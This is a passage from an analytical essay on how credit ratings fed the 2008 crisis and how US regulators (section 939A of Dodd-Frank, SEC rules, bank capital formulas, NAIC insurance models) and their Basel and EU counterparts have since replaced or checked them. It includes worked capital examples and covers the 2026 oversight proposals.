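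Griffin and Tang tested possible good reasons for going beyond the model, such as a CDO manager's unusual experience or insurance that the model ignored, and found that they did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, so the agency's extra judgement seems to have made the ratings less accurate. The abstract of their 2012 published version reports the same pattern and adds that the adjustments grew over time.

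The agency also applied its own definition of AAA leniently. Until April 2007, more than nine in ten of the AAA tranches met only its standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standard, the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB and been worth about 20% less, a difference of $86 billion across the sample. This estimate uses the model as the benchmark, but the model understated the risk, so correct ratings might have been lower still.

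The banks that built CDOs had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they could estimate a deal's rating before requesting one. They could then change the deal until it passed, much as a fraudster can probe a shared fraud detector for a pattern it misses. If the agency still objected, the bank could pay a small fee to cancel the contract and try another agency.

A second rating gave less protection than it appeared to. Most CDOs had ratings from at least two agencies. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of competition in CDO ratings, found that Moody's and S&P often disagreed considerably about default correlation, and even about the quality of the assets, yet typically arrived at AAA tranches of identical size. Two agencies reasoning separately from different assumptions should have reached different answers more often. The study also found that AAA tranches rated by both agencies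 were more likely to default than those rated by only one. The evidence on this point is mixed, because among CDOs of asset-backed securities, tranches with a single rating, particularly from S&P, suffered more downgrades by January 2008. Neither comparison can show the effect of the second rating itself, since banks may have sought one for a different kind of deal.

The agencies had a commercial reason to rate deals generously, because issuers paid them, and by 2006 structured products brought in 44% of Moody's revenue, more than corporate bonds did. Some analysts were uneasy, and one wrote in an internal message that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". S&P's president told Congress that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts, and Griffin and Tang note that the SEC examined over two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. Griffin and Tang's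 figures are stronger evidence than the emails, but they come from one agency and don't show what anyone there intended.

### Why so many institutions held the same securities

The rating models understated how often mortgages would default together. This error would have hurt the securities' owners in any case, but it threatened the financial system because large institutions held the same kind of security, which made their losses correlated too.

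AAA tranches of CDOs paid more interest than AAA corporate bonds. A bank whose capital requirement depends on ratings has a reason to prefer the CDO tranches, since both require the same capital. Every bank under the same rule has this incentive, so banks can end up with similar portfolios without copying each other or even knowing what the others hold. The securities that pay the most within a rating are also likely to be the ones whose risk the rating understates.

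The international standards for bank capital, Basel I and II, made AAA securities even more attractive. According to Coval and colleagues, these standards required a bank to hold only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade securities. A bank could therefore hold twice as many AAA securities with the same capital, which doubled the value of any small yield advantage to its shareholders. Coval and colleagues say that this "may have played an important role", but they do not test whether it did.

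Even a perfectly accurate rating would have left part of this problem in place, because a rating describes how likely a security is to pay in full, or how much it will pay on average, but not when it will fail. For example, a senior mortgage tranche can have the same rating as a catastrophe bond, which is issued by an insurer and defaults only after a natural disaster such as a hurricane. A hurricane does little harm to a bank's other investments, but a senior mortgage tranche is designed to fail only in a severe slump, when the bank's other investments are also losing value. If a hundred banks all hold senior mortgage tranches, nearly all of them will avoid losses in most years and then lose money in the same year, whereas only a few would lose money in a bad year if they held different catastrophe bonds.

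The growth of CDOs also drove out buyers who did their own analysis. According to the Commission, insurance companies and other informed institutions bought mortgage securities in the 1990s, and the specialist bond insurers that guaranteed these securities also examined the deals. CDO managers, who earned fees on the volume of assets they held, then bid up the price of the BBB tranches until the earlier investors withdrew. Many of the newcomers specialized in derivatives and knew little about mortgages. Wing Chau, who ran two firms that managed CDOs, told the Commission that the stability and consistency of the ratings had lulled investors, Chau included, into a sense of comfort. Investors took consistency as a sign of reliability, although ratings that all share the same error are also consistent.

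Dependence on ratings also meant that a downgrade affected many institutions at once. On the scale that insurance regulators then used, a cut from AAA to CCC raised the capital required for a bond more than thirtyfold for every insurer that held it. (The regulators later stopped relying on ratings for mortgage securities.) The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the mass downgrades triggered the collapse of the market in residential mortgage securities, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*. The downgrades were overdue corrections, but correcting a judgement that many institutions depend on can be nearly as disruptive as the original mistake.

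### The official verdicts and the case against them

In January 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the three big rating agencies "key enablers" of the meltdown and said, "This crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies" (quoted in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report*, a 2011 post on the finance blog Calculated Risk). It added that investors had often relied on ratings blindly, and that some had to use them or had capital standards that depended on them. The Commission's six Democratic members endorsed the report and the other four dissented, according to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*.

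The Senate subcommittee's bipartisan inquiry reached a similar view, describing inaccurate AAA ratings as a key cause of the crisis. Its report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, gives the law a more definite role than the Commission did. It found that legal requirements for banks, broker-dealers, insurers, pension funds and others to hold highly rated assets had created pressure on the agencies to inflate their ratings. This effect of the regulatory licence is plausible, and it agrees with the evidence from the Canadian agency DBRS that legal recognition alone can change what a rating is worth to a borrower. But the subcommittee's conclusion is about incentives, and it does not estimate how much demand the requirements produced.

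A serious objection to blaming the ratings is that most of the AAA mortgage securities eventually paid. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig later found that investors in private mortgage securities had small losses on most of those rated AAA. The simulations also show small losses. When the chance of default doubles from 5% to 10%, the senior tranche of an original pool loses its AAA rating but only 0.01% of its expected payoff. The disastrous AAA ratings were mostly on the CDOs, which banks had made by pooling the junior tranches of the original pools and dividing them into tranches again.

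CDOs were a small part of the market. By October 2008, Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion on CDOs of asset-backed securities, AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. Together, these write-offs equaled less than 1% of the roughly $11 trillion of structured securities then in existence. Losses of this size need not bring down a financial system, so something must have magnified them.

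Debt helped magnify the losses. A firm with $1 of its own capital for every $30 of assets is insolvent once the assets lose more than about 3.3% of their value. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the five major investment banks were operating with extraordinarily thin capital and that much of their borrowing was overnight, so lenders could refuse to renew it the next morning. A lender who cannot tell which firms hold the bad CDOs has reason to refuse to lend to any of them. Even a security that will eventually pay in full can then ruin its owner, who may have to sell it at a panic price. The Commission also found that the collapse of house prices set off the crisis. It attributed the crisis to human action and inaction, not to "computer models gone haywire", although it also found that firms had too often let models replace judgement.

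However, the ratings had contributed to both the debt and the house prices. The Commission observed that some of the highest leverage arose when Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and AIG kept or bought AAA tranches with little or no capital behind them, which they could do because nearly everyone regarded those tranches as safe. Demand from CDOs also gave lenders a market for loans they could not otherwise have sold, which helped push up house prices before they fell. An assessment of the ratings' role should therefore include their contribution to leverage and the housing bubble, not only what those two leave unexplained.

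The objection to blaming the law is stronger, because many of those who relied on ratings did so freely. No capital rule required CDO managers to fill new CDOs with BBB tranches. Hedge funds bought the riskiest layers, which did not carry high ratings. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS had designed many of the CDOs themselves and kept the top tranches partly because they believed their own models. Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that a very large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". He was deferring to the ratings, but the rules did not prevent him from asking what the bank owned.

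The rules also indirectly affected some buyers they did not cover. Structured investment vehicles, funds that held mostly AAA securities, raised money by selling short-term debt. Money market funds were natural buyers of that debt, and SEC rules strongly discouraged them from holding any without the top rating. It is also hard to tell how freely investors relied on ratings, because American regulators had spent seventy years using them to judge whether bonds were sound. Buyers' preference for higher-yielding AAA securities does not show whether the rules drove their choices, because an investor who trusts ratings will choose the highest-yielding AAA security just as a bank with a capital requirement will.

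### How much was due to the ratings, and how much to the law

Inaccurate ratings were the main cause of the losses on CDOs. Banks could not have sold so much repackaged BBB debt as AAA securities without the agencies' approval, and the agency that Griffin and Tang studied rated more CDO debt AAA than its own model supported. The ratings explain less of the wider crisis. With accurate ratings, house prices would probably have risen and fallen less, but heavily indebted firms that had to renew their loans every night would still have been vulnerable to a fall in prices.

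The legal requirement probably accounts for a minority of the damage that the ratings did. This is a judgement, because neither official inquiry nor Coval and colleagues estimated how much institutions would have invested in these securities if no rule had mentioned ratings. The capital rules gave banks a real incentive to buy, but the behaviour of CDO managers and of the banks' own executives suggests that much of the reliance on ratings would have happened anyway.

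The law's effect on capital is easier to establish because it does not depend on why a bank bought the securities. Even a bank that chose AAA tranches simply because it trusted Moody's had to hold only half the capital required for a lower investment-grade rating. Capital was supposed to protect banks if the ratings were wrong, but regulators used those same ratings to set how much capital banks needed. As a result, banks held the least capital against the securities that the agencies had most overrated.

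## What happened when ratings were taken out of the rules

In July 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. The order is section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the financial crisis. Each agency had a year to search its regulations for references to ratings and requirements to rely on them. It then had to replace each one with whatever standard of creditworthiness it thought appropriate.

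Congress wanted regulators and investors to rely less on a few rating firms that had just been badly wrong. It did not ask for more varied judgements, and the section required federal agencies to seek uniform standards where feasible. The section placed no duty on private investors and did not bind the states, whose insurance regulators found their own replacement for ratings of mortgage securities.

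### A formula for securitisations

The bank regulators needed a way to set capital for tranches without asking Moody's or S&P how safe they were. In 2012 and 2013 they adopted a formula, which starts from the capital a bank would need if it owned the underlying loans directly. For ordinary business loans this is 8% of their value. The formula raises the figure if borrowers have stopped paying:

K = (1 − W)k + 0.5W

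where k is the ordinary requirement and W is the share of loans in default or seriously behind. A tranche that absorbs pool losses from A to D, both above K, then needs this much capital per dollar:

pK[e^(−(A − K)/pK) − e^(−(D − K)/pK)] / (D − A)

Any part of a tranche below K requires a dollar of capital for each dollar held. The constant p controls how quickly the requirement falls as a tranche becomes more senior. Regulators set it at 0.5 for ordinary securitisations and 1.5 for repackaged ones such as CDOs.

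Under the formula, a bank that holds $100 million of a tranche absorbing losses between 20% and 30% of a pool of business loans needs $1.8 million of capital if every borrower is paying on time. If a tenth of the loans fall seriously behind, it needs $13.7 million. A rating might have taken months to change that much. An issuer also cannot get a lower capital requirement by paying for one or by choosing a different formula.

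But every bank that holds the tranche still gets the same capital requirement, as it did with ratings. The formula has no input for the correlation between the loans' defaults, which the agencies badly misjudged before 2008. It uses the same value of p for every ordinary pool. It also doesn't distinguish strong companies from weak ones, because the current standard US rules give loans to both the same 8% capital requirement. A pool of weaker borrowers pays more interest for the same capital, so banks share a reason to prefer it, much as they once preferred the highest-yielding AAA tranche.

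The choice of p matters a great deal. In 2023 the regulators proposed to raise it to 1.0, which would have lifted the requirement in the example from $1.8 million to $12.7 million with no change in the loans. That proposal failed. A new one, which the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) announced on 19 March 2026 jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, keeps p at 0.5. (The OCC is the office of the Comptroller, who had sent banks to the rating manuals ninety years before.)

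The proposal would also lower the minimum capital requirement for securitisations that are not repackaged, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). For $100 million of a very safe tranche, the minimum would fall from $1.6 million to $1.2 million. A bank without enough data to run the formula would generally have to hold capital equal to its whole investment, which gives banks a strong reason to find out what is in the pool.

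The proposal would leave banks less room to judge the same risk differently. Cadwalader's *The U.S. Basel III Endgame Reproposal* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that a single formula would replace three existing methods. One of the three lets the largest banks start from their own estimates of losses on the loans. Regulators have reason to distrust those estimates, since a bank gains by making them low, but they also allow banks' views to differ. The rules were close to final at the start of December, and Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision expected a vote by the end of the year.

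### Judgement for money market funds

The SEC took the opposite approach with money market funds. Its old rule had combined a rating test with the adviser's own finding of minimal credit risk. After two proposals and five years, the SEC dropped the rating test in 2015 and kept little more than the adviser's finding. The fund must now consider the issuer's finances, sources of cash, industry and ability to repay in very bad conditions, and must keep its decision under review.

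Of the main substitutes, this one leaves the most room for independent judgement. Two funds can reach opposite conclusions about the same company's debt and both comply. Yet the SEC let funds keep consulting ratings as part of their analysis, and an adviser will find a purchase easier to defend if the debt had a top rating. Many funds sold to companies and institutions are also rated themselves, and they can keep that rating only by holding what the agency's criteria allow.

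The change also removed a check on careless funds, though funds that do their own credit analysis are better off without the rating test. Under the old rule, an adviser who was too optimistic about a company still could not buy its debt if the agencies disagreed. Now the rule restricts that adviser only through general limits on maturity and on how much a fund may hold of one issuer.

Mollengarden treats this rule as typical of section 939A, and thinks the reform probably added cost and ambiguity without making regulators or investors less dependent on ratings. That is plausible for small funds, which cannot afford many analysts, but less so for large managers, which already had credit departments and a legal duty to use them.

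### A default model for Regulation M

The SEC did not remove credit ratings from Regulation M until 2023, thirteen years after the Dodd-Frank Act. The regulation bars banks selling a new security from bidding for it during the sale, since their bids could prop up the price. It had long exempted investment-grade bonds, which are hard to manipulate because they trade mainly on their yield and credit quality.

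Under the 2023 version, a bond or preferred share qualifies if its issuer has less than a 0.055% chance of defaulting within a year, about one in 1,800. The lead bank on the deal calculates the chance with a structural credit risk model and keeps a record. Models of this type treat a company as in default if its assets become worth less than its debts. In the simplest version, the bank works out how far the company is from that point:

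distance = [ln(V/B) + m − s²/2] / s

V is the value of the company's assets, B its debts, m the expected growth of the assets over the year and s their volatility. If the assets' growth follows a bell curve, a default risk of 0.055% corresponds to a distance of about 3.26.

Suppose a company has assets of $100 million, debts of $50 million and no expected growth. If the volatility of its assets is 20%, its distance to default is 3.37 and its chance of default is 0.04%, so its bond qualifies. At 21%, the distance falls to 3.20 and the chance rises to 0.07%, and the bond no longer qualifies. Asset volatility can't be observed directly, so analysts estimate it with models, usually from the share price, and two reasonable methods can easily differ by a percentage point.

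Lead banks may choose among commercial and public models, but these differ less than their number suggests, because they share a basic design and draw on the same share prices and balance sheets. If share prices understate the risk in a whole industry, all the models will too. One of the best-known versions belongs to Moody's, which bought its developer in 2002. The danger is small here, since the worst result is that a bank supports the price of a bond it should have left alone. Asset-backed securities, the class that caused the damage in 2008, qualify by how the issuer registers them, without any numerical test of credit risk.

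### Harsher ratings, and less informative ones

The Act also changed the agencies' own incentives by making it easier for investors to sue an agency that had failed to investigate properly, and for the SEC to penalise one. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang studied 26,625 rating announcements on US corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012, excluding those of financial companies. They compared the periods before and after the Act, controlling for company characteristics such as debt and profitability.

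After the Act, the odds that a bond had a junk rating were 1.19 times as high as before, and the odds of a "false warning" (a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year) were 1.84 times as high. Investors also learned less from downgrades. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the Act and 0.65% after it. The fall in share prices shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%, although that difference is statistically weaker.

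Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies were protecting themselves. An agency risks a lawsuit if it gives a high rating to a company that then fails, but nobody is likely to sue over a low rating on a company that survives. Investors know this, so they pay less attention to downgrades. The effects were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P therefore had more business to lose from a damaged reputation.

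These results depend on the statistical adjustment. The unadjusted averages moved the opposite way, with better ratings and fewer false warnings after the Act, because the economy was recovering. The measure of false warnings is also crude. Very few risky bonds default within a year, so almost any junk rating counts as a false warning, and the increase in false warnings partly reflects the same drop in ratings already reported. The price reactions are better evidence that information was lost.

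These results don't show whether section 939A worked. Federal agencies were still removing ratings from their rules in 2013, after the sample ends, and Dimitrov and colleagues attribute the change to the liability and penalty provisions, which took effect immediately. The hazard they found applies to any verifier that the law punishes for only one type of mistake. Such a verifier will make more of the other type, and so will its competitors, because they face the same law.

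One provision had a more abrupt effect. It made agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the documents for a new security, and the handful of agencies involved refused to consent to their ratings being included. SEC rules at the time required those documents to disclose the ratings of asset-backed securities, so the market for new ones froze, and the SEC suspended the requirement.

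### Who went on using ratings

The three largest agencies' share of outstanding ratings has fallen somewhat since the crisis. It was 98.8% in 2007. Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012) gives 96%, from the SEC's report of that year, and an SEC staff report (2025) gives 94.15% for the end of 2023, when S&P had 50% of the total, Moody's 32% and Fitch 12%.

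Government securities, mostly issued by cities and other local bodies, make up more than three-quarters of the count, and the big three rate nearly all of them. Without that category, their share is about 79%. In asset-backed securities, their share fell from 91% in the 2012 report to 67% at the end of 2023. DBRS and a newer agency, KBRA, took most of the rest, though the fall looks larger than it was because DBRS moved many existing ratings into the category. The list is still a barrier in some categories. In August 2026 the SEC declined to register a smaller agency, Egan-Jones, for ratings of asset-backed and government securities.

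Much of the remaining demand comes from private contracts. Pension funds and other investors set minimum ratings in the instructions they give their managers, and bond indices use ratings to decide which bonds to include. These terms often name specific agencies. KBRA's *Private and Public Ratings* mentions "investor mandates tied to incumbent ratings", a believable complaint, though KBRA competes with the incumbents. Acceptance by a private system had become somewhat like recognition by a regulator, and when BNY, a large custody bank, added ratings from Morningstar DBRS (formerly DBRS) to its collateral system in January 2026, the agency advertised it.

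A manager whose client insists on an investment-grade rating is as constrained as a bank was under the 1936 ruling. But a client can change the contract without waiting for Congress or the Comptroller, and different clients can choose different terms. Few clients seem to have changed their contracts. Ratings had become the usual way to describe credit risk in the bond market, and an investor who drops them has to explain the new standard to everybody else.

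The Federal Reserve went back to ratings in March 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the bond market. It offered to buy companies' debt, and had to decide within days which companies were sound enough. A company needed a rating of at least BBB− on 22 March, from at least two agencies if more than one rated it. A company downgraded after that date could still qualify if it was rated BB− or above, which let in Ford, downgraded on 25 March. Another programme lent money against asset-backed securities, but only those rated AAA by two agencies. At first the Federal Reserve accepted only ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch, but it later accepted those of some smaller agencies.

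Section 939A covers regulations, whereas the Federal Reserve set these conditions in the terms of its programmes. More importantly, ten years after the Act, it still relied on ratings because it needed to assess thousands of borrowers quickly and no other source was as ready to use. Using ratings from a past date was sensible because it prevented sudden downgrades from shutting companies out of a programme designed to help them.

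### Was it a mistake to remove every reference?

Mollengarden thinks Congress misread its own diagnosis. Congress objected to overreliance on ratings, which implies that some reliance is reasonable, but the Act removed "any" reference to them. Mollengarden compares this to treating obesity by ordering everyone to stop eating, and attributes it to a belief in "mandatory self-reliance", the idea that the law can compel people to think for themselves. In complex markets it often makes little sense for every investor to repeat the same research, so investors will look for someone else's judgement whatever the rules say.

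Partnoy, who had proposed the removal in 1999, was also disappointed, but for a different reason. He thought the reform had not gone far enough in practice, because investors still depended on ratings and the SEC supervised the agencies weakly. The SEC's examinations give this view some support. Its 2025 report describes an agency that for about five years failed to apply all of its own methods to one borrower, even though several committees reviewed the rating. Another kept no record of why its rating of an asset-backed security differed materially from its model's result, the same sort of gap that had inflated CDO ratings before the crisis. A third had still not fixed a fault that examiners found in 2022. Examiners now find such problems, which they had little power to do before 2006, but they are still not allowed to tell an agency that its method is wrong.

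The argument for the reform is that investors' continued reliance on ratings is not a fair test of it, because Congress could not make investors ignore ratings and did not try. Congress could end the regulatory licence, so that an agency had more to lose if investors stopped believing its ratings.

This defence seems right, and Mollengarden's objection does not really answer it. But it supports removing the ratings without justifying every replacement the regulators chose. The money fund standard is the replacement closest to what the defenders want. The formula for securitisations ended the agencies' privilege but kept what made it dangerous, because an error in the formula still affects every bank.

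### Basel and the European Union

The Basel Committee kept ratings in its international capital standards. Under the current version, a bank that lends $100 million to a company rated AA− or better needs $1.6 million of capital. It needs $6 million if the company is rated BBB and $12 million if the rating is below BB−. Countries that forbid the use of ratings have a two-step scale instead, and the bank itself decides whether the borrower is investment grade.

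Basel tried to limit deference to ratings by requiring due diligence. A bank must assess the borrower itself and hold more capital if it finds more risk than the rating suggests, but its assessment can never justify holding less. The 1936 ruling had the same asymmetry. This is a sound safeguard because it stops banks from using their own analysis to escape the rule. But it makes due diligence a weak source of independent judgement, because a bank that looks hard can only raise its own costs and so has a reason not to.

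The European Union applies the Basel scale and has put more effort into regulating the agencies. A single European authority has supervised them since 2011 and can fine them. A 2013 law forbids financial institutions to rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings and requires issuers of structured products to hire two agencies. Issuers of repackaged securities must also change agencies periodically. The same law set 2020 as the target for removing ratings from EU rules, provided a suitable alternative was found. Ratings remained in the rules after that date, including in the capital rules that took effect in 2025.

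Mollengarden prefers this approach as more pragmatic and experimental. It at least makes plain the difficulty that the American agencies met one rule at a time, that a regulator who wants a simple and consistent measure of risk will end up with one that every bank shares. Europe is still exposed to mistakes by S&P or Moody's, though those firms are now better supervised. American banks have exchanged much of that exposure for dependence on a formula, which anyone can at least check for mistakes before they do harm.

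## When insurance regulators replaced ratings with one commissioned model

State insurance regulators stopped using credit ratings for mortgage securities at the end of 2009, before Congress ordered federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. The state regulators instead commissioned one outside model for each type of security and required every insurer to use the results. This arrangement was closer to a certified-AI mandate than the rating rules were, because insurers could not choose among suppliers.

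American insurers are regulated mainly by the states, which coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC sorts bonds into six classes, called designations, which determine how much capital an insurer needs. The insurer multiplies each bond's carrying value (its value in the insurer's accounts) by the percentage for its designation. The capital requirement for the bond portfolio is the sum of these amounts, so it does not depend on whether the bonds are likely to fail together.

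Until 2009, a mortgage security's rating determined its designation. That year S&P downgraded half of all structured securities. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020) calculate in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* that under the old rules, insurers' capital requirements for mortgage securities would have quadrupled in twelve months. Rating agency representatives also told a hearing that autumn that state regulators should not rely on the agencies' ratings for regulatory purposes, according to an NAIC memo reproduced in the paper.

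### From expected loss to capital

The NAIC hired PIMCO, a bond investment firm, to model about 18,000 residential mortgage securities. A year later it hired BlackRock, an asset manager, to model commercial ones, which are backed by loans on property such as offices and shops. BlackRock also took over the residential work in 2016. Securities backed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac needed no model because they carried no capital requirement.

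The modeller estimated how much of its principal each bond would repay in five economic scenarios, and the regulators set the weight of each scenario. At the end of 2011, according to the NAIC's *Potential for Volatility in U.S. Insurer Holdings of Residential Mortgage-Backed Securities*, the best and worst scenarios were weighted 5% each and the two milder ones 20% each, which leaves 50% for the base case.

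Take an invented bond with a face value of $100. It would repay $88 in the best scenario, then $82, $75 and $68, and $62 in the worst. Its expected recovery is

0.05 × 88 + 0.20 × 82 + 0.50 × 75 + 0.20 × 68 + 0.05 × 62 = $75

Each insurer then works out how far its own carrying value, C, lies above the expected recovery, R, as a share of the carrying value:

gap = (C − R) / C

The gap determines the designation. These are the cutoffs and capital charges for life insurers that Becker and colleagues give:

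| Gap | Designation | Capital, as a share of carrying value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.85% | 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.85% to 2.95% | 2 | 1.3% |
| 2.95% to 7.3% | 3 | 4.6% |
| 7.3% to 16.5% | 4 | 10% |
| 16.5% to 26.5% | 5 | 23% |
| 26.5% or more | 6 | 30% |

An insurer that carries the bond at $85 has a gap of 11.8%, so the designation is 4 and the insurer needs $8.50 of capital. Another insurer, which bought the bond for $72 after the crash, has no gap and needs $0.29. If the bond had a CCC rating, the old rules would have given it a designation of 5 at both insurers and required $19.55 from the first and $16.56 from the second.

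It makes sense to treat the two insurers differently, because the first still expects to lose $10, while the second paid a price that already allowed for that loss. But capital is supposed to cover losses that are worse than expected. In the worst scenario, the bond repays $62, and the second insurer loses $10 with 29 cents set aside.

Accounting rules put many more bonds in this position. A life insurer had to write a bond down to its market price if the expected recovery was at least 26.5% below cost. Market prices averaged 81 cents on the dollar and modelled recoveries averaged 86, so a bond usually moved to designation 1 after the write-down. The write-down was a real loss that reduced the insurer's capital, but the insurer then had to hold almost no capital against further losses on the bond.

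### Less capital and more risk

Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, found that insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for mortgage securities in 2012, instead of the $19.36 billion the old system would have required. According to Becker and colleagues, the reduction was about 92% by 2015, and mortgage securities required less capital per dollar than insurers' other bonds, although far more of them had junk ratings.

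Under the old rules, a downgrade often led an insurer to sell a bond it owned, because the downgrade raised the capital requirement. Becker and colleagues also found that after the reform, a downgrade from investment grade to junk was 2.2 percentage points less likely to lead to the sale of a mortgage security. That is a sizeable change, since insurers sold only about 13% of their holdings of any kind in an average year. Their response to downgrades of other bonds did not change in the same way.

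The cutoffs in the table allowed a second test, because bonds just above and just below a cutoff are almost equally risky but require insurers to hold different amounts of capital. Life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a bond just above a cutoff than one just below it. Property insurers, whose capital requirements depend more on the policies they write, hardly responded at four of the five cutoffs.

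Insurers' portfolios became riskier as a result. Junk bonds averaged 2.6% of their mortgage securities from 2005 to 2008, reached 22% in 2009 because of the downgrades, and rose to 34% in 2015. The junk share of their other bonds stayed close to 5% throughout. By 2015, mortgage securities were about 8% of insurers' bonds but 40% of their junk bonds.

Insurers also bought more new risky securities. Their share of new junk-rated mortgage issues rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to safer mortgage issues. Life insurers accounted for the entire increase, but the market for these issues was too small to add much to total risk. *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (Hanley and Nikolova, 2021) reached similar conclusions. It found that insurers became less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities or raise outside capital, and that those with the largest capital savings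 were more likely to buy low-rated mortgage securities. Ellul's short summary of their work, *Paper Spotlight*, puts the total capital saving at $17.6 billion.

Fewer sales were partly a benefit, because if the old rules had forced every insurer to sell the same bonds in the same months, prices would have fallen further and hurt all of them. But Becker and colleagues point out that preventing this did not require making the relief permanent or extending it to bonds that insurers had yet to buy. They suggest that the industry's influence may partly explain why regulators did both. The insurers that gained had average assets of about $10 billion, compared with $1.7 billion for the rest. This fits the suggestion but is weak evidence for it, since large life insurers also owned more mortgage securities.

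### A better payer and a single point of error

The reform changed both who estimated the losses and how much capital a given estimate required. The change in capital requirements probably explains most of the extra risk-taking. The NAIC could have used PIMCO's estimates and required more capital, so the two studies do not show that a commissioned model judges bonds worse than rating agencies do. PIMCO's estimates seem to have been reasonable, with a correlation of about 0.8 with brokers' price quotes.

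The commissioned model also removed the conflict of interest in issuer-paid ratings, because the seller of a bond neither chose nor paid the modeller. PIMCO and BlackRock invest in bonds and could have gained by biasing their estimates, but Becker and colleagues compared the estimates with the two firms' own holdings and trades and found no unusual pattern.

However, removing the conflict at the modeller did not remove the demand for lenient treatment. Insurers now had to seek it from the regulators, who set the scenarios, the weights and the cutoffs. The asset manager AAM still tells insurers that NAIC designations for modelled securities "continue to offer better RBC treatment" than agency ratings. (RBC is risk-based capital.)

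Every insurer also depended on the same few modelling choices. In November 2012 an NAIC task force voted 11–2 for new assumptions that raised capital requirements, as Inside Mortgage Finance reported. The proposal put more weight on the pessimistic scenarios. If the earlier weights were too optimistic, the error had affected the whole industry, but a single vote could correct it for every insurer. Outside analysts could also study the proposal before the vote, whereas the rating agencies' optimism about CDOs had taken years to become apparent.

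The model's most serious weakness was that, like a rating, it reduced each bond to an average. Suppose one bond loses $3 in every scenario, while another loses $60 in the worst scenario and nothing in the others. Both have an expected recovery of $97, and an insurer that carries them at that value needs 39 cents of capital for each. The second bond is much more dangerous, because it fails in the same slump at every insurer that owns it. The NAIC found 90 bonds with this "cliff-like" profile among the 18,459 it modelled for 2011, and acknowledged that its formula treated them like any other. They made up less than 0.5% of the total, so the immediate danger was small, but the formula gave insurers no reason to avoid buying more.

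### Ratings by private letter

Outside mortgage securities, the NAIC kept using ratings. Under its *filing exemption*, adopted in 2004, an insurer does not have to submit a bond that a recognised agency has rated to the NAIC's own analysts, the Securities Valuation Office. The rating converts automatically into a designation, as the NAIC's *Rating Agencies* (2024) explains. The approved list now has eight agencies.

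The exemption also covers private letter ratings, which an agency sends to the borrower and the investors instead of publishing. These ratings suit loans that a company places directly with a few insurers, often to keep its finances confidential. However, outsiders cannot compare the rating with their own view of the borrower, and often no second agency has rated the loan.

Nearly half of life insurers' bonds are now private placements, according to *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook* (Rosanes, 2026). Traders Union's *U.S. insurers face scrutiny over private credit ratings use* cites research showing that the use of private ratings has grown tenfold since 2018. It puts privately rated investments at 12% of life insurance groups' portfolios, and up to 36% at some firms.

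Traders Union reports warnings that private ratings can make a bond look safer than comparable public ratings would, and that removing the difference could raise insurers' capital requirements. That comparison is suggestive, but privately rated bonds may differ from public ones in ways it misses. A better test is to compare a private rating with the Securities Valuation Office's own assessment of the same bond. The NAIC now proposes to look for bonds whose grade rose by more than three notches after a rating agency took over from the NAIC's analysts or from another agency. On the six-designation scale, three notches can separate BBB from BB, and a life insurer needs about three and a half times as much capital for a BB bond.

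However, *Private Credit and Insurance Regulation* (2026), from a law and economics think tank, estimated that insurers with more private debt were not financially weaker than their peers, and that insurers that increased their holdings did not become more likely to fail. This is evidence against the idea that private credit is already weakening insurers. The findings are less reassuring about the ratings, because an inflated rating does no visible damage until borrowers start to default.

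In June 2026 hackers entered the NAIC's systems through a flaw in Oracle software, which they also used against more than 100 other organisations. Some rating agencies paused their data feeds, and from 18 June the NAIC stopped converting ratings into new designations for all insurers (Recamara, 2026, *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach*). All the feeds were back by mid-August, and the NAIC gave insurers extra time to file private ratings. The eight agencies on the list gave no protection against this outage because all their ratings passed through one office.

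### The 2026 plan to check the agencies

Since January 2026, state regulators have had more leeway to challenge individual ratings. The NAIC also wants to check the rating agencies. In a draft framework prepared with the consultancy PwC, the NAIC (2026) admits to "blind reliance" on them. Each agency supplies the table that converts its own ratings into designations, and the NAIC has no process for checking whether one agency's BBB means the same as another's. In 2024, the designations of more than 152,000 securities relied on agency ratings.

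The framework would pick out agencies and types of bond that are growing fast or that make up a large part of insurers' portfolios. Statistical tests would show whether the agencies agree about similar bonds. Where they disagree, or where there is too little data, the NAIC's staff would review the agency's methods and might produce their own ratings for a sample of the bonds. A difference of more than three notches would require further review. The penalties range from putting the agency on a watchlist, through requiring a second rating or changing the agency's conversion table, to removing it from the list of accepted agencies.

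Regulators received about 90 pages of comments, many of them critical, according to *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* (Hilton, 2026). Life insurers supported the idea but complained that the draft left important definitions and thresholds open. Fitch wanted the NAIC to judge agencies by how often the bonds they rated had defaulted. S&P warned that rewarding agreement could lead to "herd behavior" among agencies and increase systemic risk.

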